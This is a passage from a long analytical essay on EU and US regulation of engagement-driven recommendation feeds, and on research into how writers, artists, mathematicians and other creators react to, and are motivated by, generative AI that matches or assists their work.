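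Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act prohibits the designated companies from favoring their own products over rivals' similar ones in rankings, and requires fair and non-discriminatory ranking conditions. Article 13 bars them from using design to get around their duties. Franck and Peitz conclude that the Act protects certain choices from recommendation power but doesn't regulate that power itself. A ranking that is fair to sellers may still serve buyers poorly.

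Harm is hard to prove because sellers respond to how a platform recommends products. If the platform started taking price into account, some sellers would cut their prices, so a comparison that holds today's prices fixed could misjudge the size or even the direction of the effect.

### The cases against TikTok

The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their design creates. The Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok under the Act in 2026. In February it objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised feed, saying these features could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Findings on the protection of minors followed in July.

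The third set, on 6 November, concerns the ranking. The Commission says the feed draws people into long runs of similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image, most of which are harmless individually. Investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that regulators want TikTok to give more weight to explicit preferences and to stop using viewing time to choose recommendations. This would be a much larger change than adding a button, because it would replace the feed's main source of evidence.

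TikTok calls the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and says its users already have direct control. None of the findings is a final decision. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its annual worldwide revenue.

The audits partly support the Commission, since they found that TikTok's feed can adapt to a single interest within 200 videos. But in other tests the feed moved accounts away from videos about climate change and vaccines, which partly supports TikTok. Neither result shows how many vulnerable people get long runs of distressing videos.

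### What company documents reveal

American plaintiffs have mostly sued over design, because US law protects platforms from most claims about what their users post. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a total of $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. The lawsuits have made internal documents public, but a verdict about one person doesn't establish what the same design does to others.

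At the Los Angeles trial, the plaintiff's lawyer showed emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Mark Zuckerberg set goals of increasing the time people spent on Meta's services by more than 10%. Zuckerberg testified that the company had since changed its approach. The emails are good evidence that Meta once treated time spent as a target, not only as a by-product of showing people what they liked, but they can't show what Meta designs its ranking to do now.

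Faulty redactions in Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok made internal company documents readable in 2024. The documents describe a test of a prompt that appeared after 60 minutes, in which teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok judged the tool partly by whether media coverage of it improved public trust, and a project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." TikTok replied that the complaint quoted its documents misleadingly and out of context. Plaintiffs do choose passages that help them, but the size of the reduction is harder to explain that way. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, limits that adults set for themselves, with guidance, cut use by 22 minutes a day.

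Bloomberg later reported on an internal TikTok review of the case of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after the app showed him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Martin writes that Nasca was in a comparison group of about 10 per cent of users, from whom the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. TikTok could use such a group to measure effects that regulators and independent researchers have had to infer from outside.

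### Off switches, defaults and disclosure

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. In September it had proposed the KIDS Act, a bill on children's safety. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) observe in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act would require companies to let people turn off features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and streaks that reward daily use. The KIDS Act would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children.

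Article 3 of the Digital Fairness Act would also confirm that continuing to use a service can count as a commercial decision (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, 2026). A company offering a free service could then break consumer law by manipulating someone into scrolling, even if she bought nothing. The Act is not yet law. The Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after they enter into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

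The main dispute is over who should have to act. The Commission considered having the attention-maximising features off by default but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and people's experience. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that an off switch leaves users to protect themselves from practices that companies design and test for profit. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, which companies made so tiresome to refuse that people blamed the law. She works for the campaign group EDRi, which had already asked for such features to be off by default. During the consultation, Apple, Google, TikTok and others argued that existing law already covers the harms, according to the summary in EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*.

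An off switch lets people who like autoplay keep it, but people who don't want it and would never find the switch are helped only if autoplay is off by default. Suppose, as an illustration, that 60 of every 100 users want autoplay, 40 don't, and only one in ten ever changes a setting. Starting with autoplay on leaves 36 people with a feature they don't want, while starting with it off leaves 54 without one they do want. On numbers alone, it is better to start with autoplay on. But those 54 can simply press play, and they will notice that the feature is missing, so more than one in ten would probably look for the setting. People who watch for an hour longer than they meant to may never connect this with a setting.

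Domínguez de Olazábal cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58 per cent of respondents who favoured EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. This is weak evidence of what the public wants, because people who answer consultations tend to have strong views and the figure leaves out those who opposed any action. Broad defaults can also have side effects, as when Meta's chronological feeds showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources. Turning off autoplay by default is safer than turning off ranking, because people can still play the same videos by pressing a button.

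Disclosure interferes least with the choices of users and companies and costs companies least, but on present evidence it is also the least effective measure. In the e-book experiment, "Sponsored" labels left most of a chatbot's persuasive effect intact. An explanation of a ranking's main parameters, which a few people read once, is unlikely to do more for people as they scroll, though it can help journalists, regulators and rival developers check what a company is doing.

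A setting that each student turns on individually also can't free them from the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues described, in which students stay on Instagram because their friends do. A default that applies to all of them at once might free them, because a student who stopped scrolling after half an hour would no longer be the only one missing later posts.

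## How people react when machines write and paint as well as they do

Someone can have full control over what she watches and buys and still become discouraged because a program does her work better than she does. In self-determination theory, this would threaten her need for competence. Her reaction may depend on how good the program is and on her beliefs about it, which can be wrong.

### Imitating fifty authors

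In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes with three language models. The writers and models produced passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. Both worked from the same instructions, which included 20 extracts from the author's books, a description of the style and an outline of the passage's content. The human writers earned $75 per passage, chose which authors to imitate and had no time limit.

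The researchers then gave one model, GPT-4o, extra training on the complete works of 30 living authors from the list, using a separate copy of the model for each author. They cut the books into short passages, had software summarise each one, and trained each copy to turn the summaries back into its author's prose. They left the passages that the contest asked for out of the training.

The judges were 516 college-educated general readers and the 28 writers, who never judged their own work. They compared a writer's version of a passage with an AI's, without knowing which was which. The table shows how often the judges found the AI's version better written and how often they found it closer to the author's style. The first row is calculated from the study's odds ratios.

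| | Writers: quality | Writers: style | General readers: quality | General readers: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with instructions only | 27% | 29% | 57% | 51% |
| AI also trained on the author's books | 58% | 74% | 70% | 80% |

The writers preferred the AI's style after its extra training about three times out of four. The paper reports this as an odds ratio of 8.16, which looks more dramatic. This ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI by the odds of choosing the human, which squares the advantage, so it does not mean that the AI won eight times as often as it lost.

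A related paper on the same contest, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* by Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), settled each pair by majority vote. The expert judges preferred the human text in 82.7 per cent of pairs when the AI was given only instructions, and the AI's text in 62 per cent after the extra training. Majority voting makes any preference look stronger. If each of three judges has a 73 per cent chance of choosing the human text, it will win the majority in about 82 per cent of pairs. According to the abstract, the 131 lay judges consistently preferred the AI, but before the extra training they had no clear preference on style and only a weak one on quality.

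The extra training worked partly by removing clichés and other habits the writers had disliked. A detection program recognised 97 per cent of the passages from models given only instructions, but 3 per cent of those from the specially trained models.

The contest was unequal because the trained models had learned from every book an author had published, while the writers had 20 extracts and whatever they remembered. It also tested imitation, so it can't show whether a model could match these writers in their own voices. More than 86,000 people took a New York Times quiz comparing human and AI passages, and 54 per cent preferred the AI's. However, FlowingData's *AI or human writing passages* (2026) points out that such short pieces don't require sustained coherence. But the models in the contest date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

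### Choosing a favourite picture

In late 2024 a blogger posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, and asked readers which were which. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people. The median respondent got 60 per cent right, compared with the 50 per cent that guessing would give. The two pictures most often chosen as favourites were both AI-made.

Among people with the most negative opinion of AI art, 47 per cent of favourite pictures were AI-made, compared with 60 per cent among those with the most positive opinion. Since 52 per cent of all the pictures were AI-made, the critics chose them almost as often as they would have by picking at random. Many didn't realise their favourite was AI-made, because people tended to assume that a human had made a picture they loved. They judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6 per cent of the time, compared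 with 54.6 per cent when other respondents judged the same pictures.

Chen and colleagues offer two main explanations. People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may take their own enjoyment as a sign that a person did. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, someone could regularly enjoy AI art and still have a low opinion of it.

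The test doesn't show that AI pictures are usually as good as human ones, because the organiser enlarged the set after receiving many exceptionally good entries from people who make AI art, according to Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*. Other comparisons have mixed results. In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025), AI and human paintings got nearly the same average rating, but there were only two of each. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* reports that people tended to prefer the human picture when they had to choose between it and an AI one, but that ratings of single pictures didn't reliably detect this preference.

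### Writers who preferred the machine's text

A few weeks after the writing contest, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the 28 writers. Before the interview, each writer received 15 pairs of passages. In ten, a judge had preferred an AI's passage to the writer's own. In the other five, the writer had preferred an AI's passage to a colleague's.

Many people were shaken. One woman was "pretty horrified" and said she had thought she was better at recognising AI writing. Another, who had imitated an author she admired, began to doubt her grasp of language and wondered if she would ever write at that level. A man asked, "What's the thing that is mine alone?" and went back to his own work to look for something a program couldn't mimic.

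Some also lost trust in their own taste. One worried that she had rewarded passages for being easy to read and overlooked more original ones. Another said choosing the AI's writing herself had disappointed her more than learning that others had chosen it. Chakrabarty and Dhillon describe these reactions as an identity crisis and an erosion of aesthetic confidence.

The list probably made the reactions stronger, because the human had lost in every pair on it. Some of the winning passages came from models given only instructions, which had lost most of their contests with these writers, so a representative list would have included many human wins. The interviewer also asked directly whether the discovery had affected the writers' confidence, and nobody measured that confidence beforehand or months later.

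The writers had more reason to doubt their ability to detect AI than their ability to recognise good prose. The judges had to pick the better passage, not the human one, so a writer who chose the AI's version may have judged correctly. The writers also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did, which suggests that they were applying shared standards.

### Why an AI label can raise confidence

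Reich and Teeny (2025) report an apparently opposite result in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* In a series of experiments, they showed people the same joke, drawing, poem or story and said that either an AI or another survey participant had made it. They then asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how confident they were that they could do better.

| Confidence of producing something better | Told that an AI made it | Told that a person made it |
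|---|---|---|
| Joke | 3.71 | 3.24 |
| Drawing | 4.07 | 3.00 |
| Poem | 3.74 | 2.91 |
| Story | 5.00 | 3.90 |
| Factual paragraph about rain | 3.05 | 3.03 |

The poem was by Robert Frost, so in this case people were more confident of outdoing a great poet when they thought an AI had written his poem. After the story, 23.5 per cent of those who thought an AI had written it also agreed to write one themselves, compared with 14.5 per cent of the others. In another experiment, where people wrote their own caption for a cartoon, those who had seen a supposedly AI-written caption thought their own was funnier, but independent raters found no difference.

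Reich and Teeny explain this by social comparison. A woman who wonders whether she tells stories well may recall how well her friends usually tell them and rate herself against that standard. Thinking her friends are better (an upward comparison) usually lowers her confidence, while thinking they are worse (a downward comparison) usually raises it. The comparison has to seem relevant, which is why few runners feel slow when a car overtakes them.

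Participants thought AI was worse than people at creative work, so those who saw the AI label could make a downward comparison. They thought AI was about as good as people at factual writing, and the label made no difference there. This pattern supports downward comparison as the explanation, but the experiments can't show that seeing AI work raises confidence above its usual level. All participants saw someone else's work before rating their own ability, so some of the gap may have arisen because seeing a person's work lowered confidence.

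### How both findings can hold

The survey participants saw a label and relied on what they already thought of AI, but the writers learned that other experts had judged an AI's work better than their own. The writers had been comparing themselves with something they considered worse than them, and now they were comparing themselves with something better.

Reich and Teeny's other experiments suggest that the same person could react in both ways. People who saw an AI's work were less confident when they were told the AI was emotionally deep or authentic than when they were told it lacked these qualities. In one experiment, seeing a good cartoon caption instead of a poor one also lowered confidence, by 1.40 points, while labeling the caption as an AI's instead of a person's raised it by 0.42. The two effects were roughly independent, so a good caption from an AI would leave people less confident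 than a poor one from a person.

If this is right, the boost should shrink as people's opinion of AI improves, and become a loss once they think it is better than they are. The experiments ended in February 2025, so the boost may already be smaller.

Expertise could also explain part of the difference. A survey participant who can't write a funnier caption has lost nothing important, but the writers had spent years learning to do this and hoped to make a living from it. To separate the effect of expertise from that of evidence, researchers could give some writers and some lay people only a label, and show others from both groups the full results of a blind contest they had entered. Measuring everyone's confidence before, just after and some months later would show whether the loss lasts.

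### What readers do once they know

Raj, Berg and Seamans found in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* that people rated the same piece of creative writing lower if they believed that an AI had written it or helped to. Across 16 experiments with 27,491 people, the average drop was 6.2 per cent, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried giving the AI human qualities and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty. The penalty seemed to arise because people found the writing less authentic.

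Those experiments ended in June 2024. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), which describes a newer and much smaller experiment, found no reliable penalty. In it, 254 people read one of two very short stories, both written by an AI, with a human author's name, an AI's name or no name. Average ratings out of seven were 4.72 with the human name and 4.52 with the AI's. That gap is about 4 per cent, close to the penalty in the larger study, but too small for an experiment of this size to distinguish from chance. Stories with no name were rated lowest, at 4.37, which a simple penalty for AI authorship wouldn't explain.

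The label had a much clearer effect on how much work people thought the story had taken. They typically guessed 148 minutes for the human author and six for the AI, and those who imagined more work enjoyed the story more. People who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story credited to the AI, while AI enthusiasts made little distinction between the two labels.

ECU's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026) reports a similar preference for human-made pictures, but the bias may be weaker outside experiments. According to PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive color and brightness*, a meta-analysis by Alwin de Rooij found the bias particularly strong in online studies, and he plans to test it in galleries and museums.

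*Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,708 people, who found the same artwork less creative and less awe-inspiring when it was labelled as AI-made. The effect was stronger among those who believed that only humans can be creative. Millet and colleagues suggest that people mark AI art down to protect this belief from a threat. But someone who thinks that creativity requires a human mind would give a machine's picture a lower score for creativity even if they didn't feel threatened.

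A blind test measures a reader's taste in prose, but it misses part of her preference if she cares who wrote the book. One of the writers said that readers buy a book expecting "another mind at work on the other side". For a reader who wants that, the author's identity is part of what she is choosing, just as it matters to most people whether a love letter came from the person who signed it. Treating the blind choice as people's real preference and the penalty for an AI label as prejudice repeats the mistake of assuming that clicks reveal what people want. Prejudice is a better explanation when people claim that the label had no effect on their opinion of the prose.

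### What happened to Go

Players of the board game Go have lived with superior machines for longer than writers have. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. Lee retired in 2019 and said that even if he became the best human player, there would still be an opponent nobody could defeat.

Most Go professionals kept playing, and they improved. In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a Go program to assess more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves changed little for decades, then rose after programs surpassed human players. Players also tried more new moves. This is evidence that a skilled profession can survive defeat by machines, though move quality doesn't measure whether players enjoy the game as much or feel as good at it.

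Go has an advantage over many other kinds of work because, even when a program can beat everyone, two people can still play a match that neither is sure to win, and the winner still receives the prize. Spectators want to know which person will win, just as they watch sprinters even though cars are faster. Once players stop seeing the program as a rival, they can compare themselves with one another again.

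### Mathematicians in 2026

A theorem is different, because the credit goes mainly to whoever proves it first. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes announcing his best theorem on a conference slide and never writing it up. He had hoped that a younger mathematician would develop it, but realised that claiming the result had removed the incentive. A program that proves hundreds of theorems could remove that incentive across a whole field.

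In autumn 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results. In *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, Thompson (2026) quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022 and said he had cried in the night: "They have annihilated my field of research." Steven Strogatz, a Cornell mathematician, described "enormous grief" but said he was exhilarated on some days. The following month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) calls her response to the year's events an existential crisis.

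Others are enthusiastic. In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), a mathematician says he is "extremely excited" about the future of the field, although a month earlier he had written that Anthropic had beaten him to a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which he had been working on. He sees denial, anger, bargaining and depression among his colleagues, but expects some of them to deny that they are grieving.

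These accounts can't show how common each reaction is, because reporters look for striking quotations and people in distress have more reason to write about it. But they weaken the idea that only people unsure of their ability feel the loss, since a Fields medallist has better proof of his talent than almost anyone.

### Pride, income and meaning

Thompson wondered whether the mathematicians' grief was just bruised ego, like a boy's when his big brother knocks down his tower of blocks. One way to tell the possible causes apart is to ask what would relieve the distress.

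If the cause is injured pride, the distress should ease when people stop comparing themselves with the program. The writer who doubted her grasp of language might recover if she went back to comparing herself with other writers. Judging by Go, many people can make this change, though Lee apparently couldn't or didn't want to.

People would still fear for their income, but a secure salary would relieve that fear. One of the writers called AI a threat to making a living from the craft, and others worried most about new authors. They have reason to worry, because Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that training a model on an author's books and generating enough text for a novel typically costs $81, while the writers in their study would earn $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 doesn't include the human work of turning the output into a publishable book. Early-career mathematicians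 have a similar problem, because universities hire them largely for the theorems they prove.

Some people would still feel a loss even if their pride and income were safe. Hampshire (2026), in *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, describes a "profound spiritual crisis". He considers the consoling idea that people could keep learning and teaching mathematics, admire the machines' proofs and write their own for fun. He notes that nobody would pay for this, but he doesn't think pay is the main problem.

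How much meaning a person loses depends on what she thought the work was for. Bessis quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", and that theorems are only a means to them. On that view, a program's proof leaves a person with as much to understand as before. One of the writers valued writing as "a way of seeing or a way of thinking", which no program can do for her. Someone who hoped to give the world a proof or a style that nobody else could have produced has lost more, and it isn't vain of her to mind.

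These causes also affect whether a decision to stop is autonomous. A mathematician who quits research because she wanted to discover things first, and now doubts she can, may be acting on a considered view of her own aims. A novelist who quits after seeing a list of only her defeats is relying on a misleading picture of her ability, even though nobody has pressed her to stop.

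## What using generative AI does to creators' motivation and sense of authorship

Many writers and artists who worry that AI will outdo them also use it. It can save them time and improve their work by supplying ideas, sentences or pictures, but it may also take over the parts they enjoyed or leave them unsure how much of the result is theirs. Researchers have tested these effects mostly on short tasks, often with tools that companies have since improved.

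### Illustrators who stopped sooner

Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, asked 219 professional and student illustrators to draw two scenes from novels, with up to 150 minutes for each. Everyone drew the first picture without AI. For the second, 168 could use a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, while the other 51, chosen at random, again worked without it. Good drawings could win prizes of up to 10,000 yuan. The researchers recorded the work, and experts who didn't know who had used AI scored its quality at 15-minute intervals.

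The average picture made with AI scored 53 out of 100 after 15 minutes, a level that took an hour to reach without AI. Progress then slowed, and the experts could detect no further improvement after about an hour, whereas pictures made without AI kept improving for about two hours. Among people who worked the full 150 minutes, pictures made with AI were not detectably better than those made without it.

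Access to the program cut working time by an average of 24 minutes. Of the illustrators who had it, 77 per cent spent less time on their second picture than on their first, and 36 per cent made a worse picture the second time. Most of those whose work got worse had also spent less time on it. Chen and colleagues conclude that for these illustrators, lost motivation outweighed the program's help.

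The fact that 36 per cent of the illustrators did worse the second time is weak evidence that AI made them worse. An artist's work varies from one picture to the next, so about half would have done worse even if AI had made no difference. Average quality rose by 0.15 standard deviations, an increase that could be due to chance. The experiment does provide good evidence that AI shortened the work.

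The word "motivation" is also open to question, because the paper infers motivation from how much an artist's work improves if she continues and from when she stops. Artists were more likely to stop after 15 minutes of work that had added little quality, and this tendency was about as strong with AI as without it. Suppose an artist always stops once 15 minutes of work adds fewer than four points. The scores below are invented.

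| Minutes worked | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 90 | 105 | 120 | 135 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without AI | 20 | 33 | 44 | 53 | 60 | 66 | 71 | 75 | 78 |
| Score with AI | 53 | 62 | 68 | 71 | 73 | 75 | 77 | 78 | 79 |

Without AI, she stops after 135 minutes with a score of 78. With AI, she stops after 60 minutes with a score of 71. Her picture is worse even though the program helped her at every point and she cares about quality as much as before. Whether she was right to stop depends on what else she could do with the 75 minutes. The real artists' behaviour is consistent with this sensible response to lower returns, but they may also have lost some drive. An artist who finds it dull to correct a program's picture might stop for both reasons.

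Skill also counted for less among people who used AI. In the comparison group, people who did well on the first picture tended to do well on the second, with a correlation of 0.43. Among those who used AI, the correlation was 0.13, which could be chance. That is discouraging for people who have spent years learning to draw, but good news for those who can imagine a scene and can't draw it.

### Going back to unaided work

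In four studies published in 2025, Wu, Liu and colleagues asked more than 3,500 participants about their motivation. Some used AI for a task such as writing a Facebook post or a performance review, then did a different task without it. In *Research*, a summary for managers published by the American Association for Physician Leadership, the researchers report that this group's intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11 per cent when they moved to the second task, and their boredom rose by 20 per cent. Motivation and boredom changed little among people who worked without AI throughout.

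Participants felt less in control while they used AI, but this feeling recovered when they worked alone, so a continuing lack of control can't explain why they were bored. A simpler explanation is contrast, since someone who has just watched a program draft an email in seconds may find it slow to write the next piece alone. The studies measured a change between one task and the next, so they don't show whether people who switch between using AI and working alone for months get used to the contrast.

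### Work that feels less personal

In three studies for *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) asked 651 American and British adults who used AI at least twice a week to recall one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. Participants rated how they had felt about each. The table shows average ratings from the second study, on scales from 1 to 7, and effect sizes from the first two studies. The effect size is the average gap between each person's two ratings, divided by how much that gap varied between people, and 0.5 is usually considered medium. Authenticity means feeling like oneself while making the work.

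| | Made alone | Made with AI | Effect size, study 1 | Effect size, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 6.21 | 4.97 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Positive emotions | 5.47 | 4.56 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Intrinsic motivation | 4.81 | 4.21 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Guilt | 1.41 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Shame | 1.40 | 1.66 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The third study found a similar gap in authenticity, with an effect size of 0.53, but it didn't measure emotions or motivation. Where emotions were measured, people felt more guilt and shame about work made with AI, although most felt little of either.

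All three studies relied on participants' memories, and the researchers never assigned anyone to work with or without AI, although the paper calls the studies experiments. The researchers randomised only the order of the two memories and, in the third study, a passage meant to make people feel more or less love for the work they had made alone. The passage had no detectable effect.

People choose when to use AI, and they may use it for work that matters less to them. In the second study, 59 people recalled a craft, hobby or home project they had made alone, but only 25 recalled one made with AI. A hand-knitted jumper might feel more personal than an AI-assisted poster even if using AI had no effect on that feeling.

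The gap in intrinsic motivation disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how much effort each work had taken. People may find easy work less absorbing, whatever makes it easy, or they may have been less interested from the start and so made less effort and used AI. The gap in authenticity remained after the adjustment, but it depended only slightly on how much AI had contributed, so some of it may come from knowing that AI was involved at all. An experiment that Brookings describes supports this. People who believed that AI had written some slogans found the task slightly less meaningful and wanted to put noticeably less effort into it, although they hadn't worked with an AI themselves.

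### Ownership, control and expertise

*Vibe Interventions* (2026) distinguishes psychological ownership, the feeling that a result is "mine", from the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions. Claiming authorship is different from both. Draxler and colleagues reported in 2024 that people put their names to AI-generated text they didn't feel was theirs.

Creators' motivation and sense of authorship weaken as a program does more of the work. *Subjective task load and psychological ownership in generative AI collaborative music creation* (He, 2026) describes a study in which 162 Chinese students composed 30 seconds of music. In one group, the program offered only chords or short continuations. In another, it produced the whole piece and the student could make at most one small edit. Half of the students had at least six years of musical training, and the rest had no more than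 two.

| Average rating out of 7 | Ownership: AI helps a little | Ownership: AI writes the piece | Agency: AI helps a little | Agency: AI writes the piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 4.92 | 4.03 | 4.96 | 3.92 |
| Trained musicians | 5.23 | 3.82 | 5.18 | 3.45 |

When the program wrote the piece, ownership was 1.4 points lower among trained musicians and 0.9 points lower among novices. The musicians probably had more to give up, since a novice might not have been able to write the piece anyway. The low agency ratings were also accurate, because these students could change almost nothing. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) reports that creative professionals felt less ownership than AI professionals did when using the same tool, but only two creative professionals took part.

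People don't always mind handing over control. Lee, Yin and colleagues ran an experiment with 269 people and a survey of 270, according to beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*. Compared with writing unaided, relying passively on AI lowered people's sense of ownership by 20 per cent, and their confidence and sense of meaning by 10 per cent. Yet HR Dive reports that they enjoyed the task more and were happier with the result. Working actively with the AI reduced these declines. The tasks were workplace writing, and people may be glad to feel less attached to a routine memo. In *Beyond Performance*, Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026) also found that using AI lowered meaning and ownership among 408 people, but less so among those satisfied with their jobs.

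Making AI suggestions sound more like the writer may slightly increase the writer's sense of ownership. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) found that two kinds of AI assistance lowered ownership ratings by 1.03 and 0.85 points, and that personalisation restored 0.43 points. Draxler's team earlier found no benefit from personalisation alone, but people felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text. Being able to change a sentence seems to matter more to writers' sense of ownership than whether it sounds like them.

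### Rivals and collaborators

*Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026) surveyed 403 professional writers who used AI. Those who saw it as a collaborator reported higher productivity and job satisfaction, but put less effort into maintaining their skills. Those who saw it as a rival put more effort into their skills and their relationships with other writers, with no detectable difference in productivity or satisfaction.

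NYU Tandon's *Rivalry and Collaboration Attitudes* (2026) found that writers who saw AI as a rival had more experience with it than writers who didn't see it strongly as either a rival or a collaborator. In earlier interviews by the same team, some writers described looking for AI's weak points, such as writing about particular communities. This kind of rivalry is more hopeful than the loss of confidence some writers felt after a blind contest.

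Many writers held both views. They reported high productivity and worked hard on their skills, but were less satisfied than those who saw AI only as a collaborator. The researchers recommend holding both views, but a single survey can't establish that doing so causes the benefits. Love of the craft, for example, may lead a writer both to practise more and to resent a machine that imitates it. Writers reported how their effort to develop skills had changed, but the researchers didn't test those skills. Dividing the writers into four types was also partly the researchers' choice, since three types fitted the data slightly better.

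### Better stories that are more alike

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) found that ideas from AI can improve individual stories while making them more similar. The study asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence adventure story for young readers. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered ideas.

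Writers who could get five ideas scored 8.1 per cent higher for novelty and 9 per cent higher for usefulness, which included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story. The gains were mainly among writers who had done poorly on a creativity test that asked for ten words as different from each other as possible. The most creative writers gained little. When both groups could get five ideas, raters judged their stories about equally good.

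To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser converted each story into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared it with the average of the other stories in its group. Stories were more similar by 0.87 points when writers were offered one idea and by 0.72 when they were offered five. These increases were modest, since scores for unaided stories ranged over about 8 points. The design may have exaggerated them, because everyone writing about the same setting got ideas from the same request. Letting writers describe what they wanted might have produced more varied ideas.

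Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma. Each writer has a reason to use AI, but if they all do, readers get a narrower choice of stories. Similarly, in the shop experiment, recommendations sometimes broadened what each customer bought while concentrating total sales.

Other studies mostly agree that using AI reduces variety. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research in which human essays added two to eight times as much to a collection's variety as essays by GPT-4. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), variety fell as more people used the same AI, but finer control and a wider mix of AI systems helped to preserve it. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) found that as writers kept working, they moved away from the AI's first suggestions and recovered much, but not all, of the lost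 variety. Chen and colleagues, however, found no loss of variety in their illustrators' pictures.

### When the creator stays in charge

In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone one day and another with ChatGPT the next. For the second story, each student was randomly assigned one of three sets of rules, which differed in who made the decisions.

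| How students wrote | Similarity to other stories | Genres per story |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, on the first day | 0.647 | 3.45 |
| Student planned the story, AI drafted and edited it | 0.710 | 3.55 |
| Student and AI worked together throughout | 0.743 | 3.76 |
| AI did everything, student approved or rejected it | 0.779 | 4.07 |

Students who could only approve or reject the AI's output produced stories that mixed more genres individually but were the most alike as a group. The change in their stories' quality was 0.43 points worse, on a seven-point scale, than the change among students who worked with the AI throughout. They also expressed less pride, and one student felt "super removed from the content of the story". Giving up the creative decisions didn't save them time, since they took about as long as the other groups.

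Everyone wrote alone first, so random assignment supports only the comparison between the three AI groups. The rules were also stricter than in ordinary use, and the model was ChatGPT 3.5. A newer model might write a better story without the student's ideas. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the differences in satisfaction to last longer, because they think people want to make creative decisions themselves.

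Other evidence also favours active use. In *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026) gave some of 360 participants access to ChatGPT for a short composition. Access raised the average creativity rating, but only people who used ChatGPT did better, and ratings were highest at around eight requests. People chose how much to use it, so the most successful users may have differed from the others to begin with. Asking for ideas helped mainly because people then used more of the AI's wording, so a higher rating doesn't show that someone's own ideas had improved. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a review of earlier experiments, found better results from combining people and AI on creative tasks than on decisions, although only about a tenth of its data concerned creative tasks.

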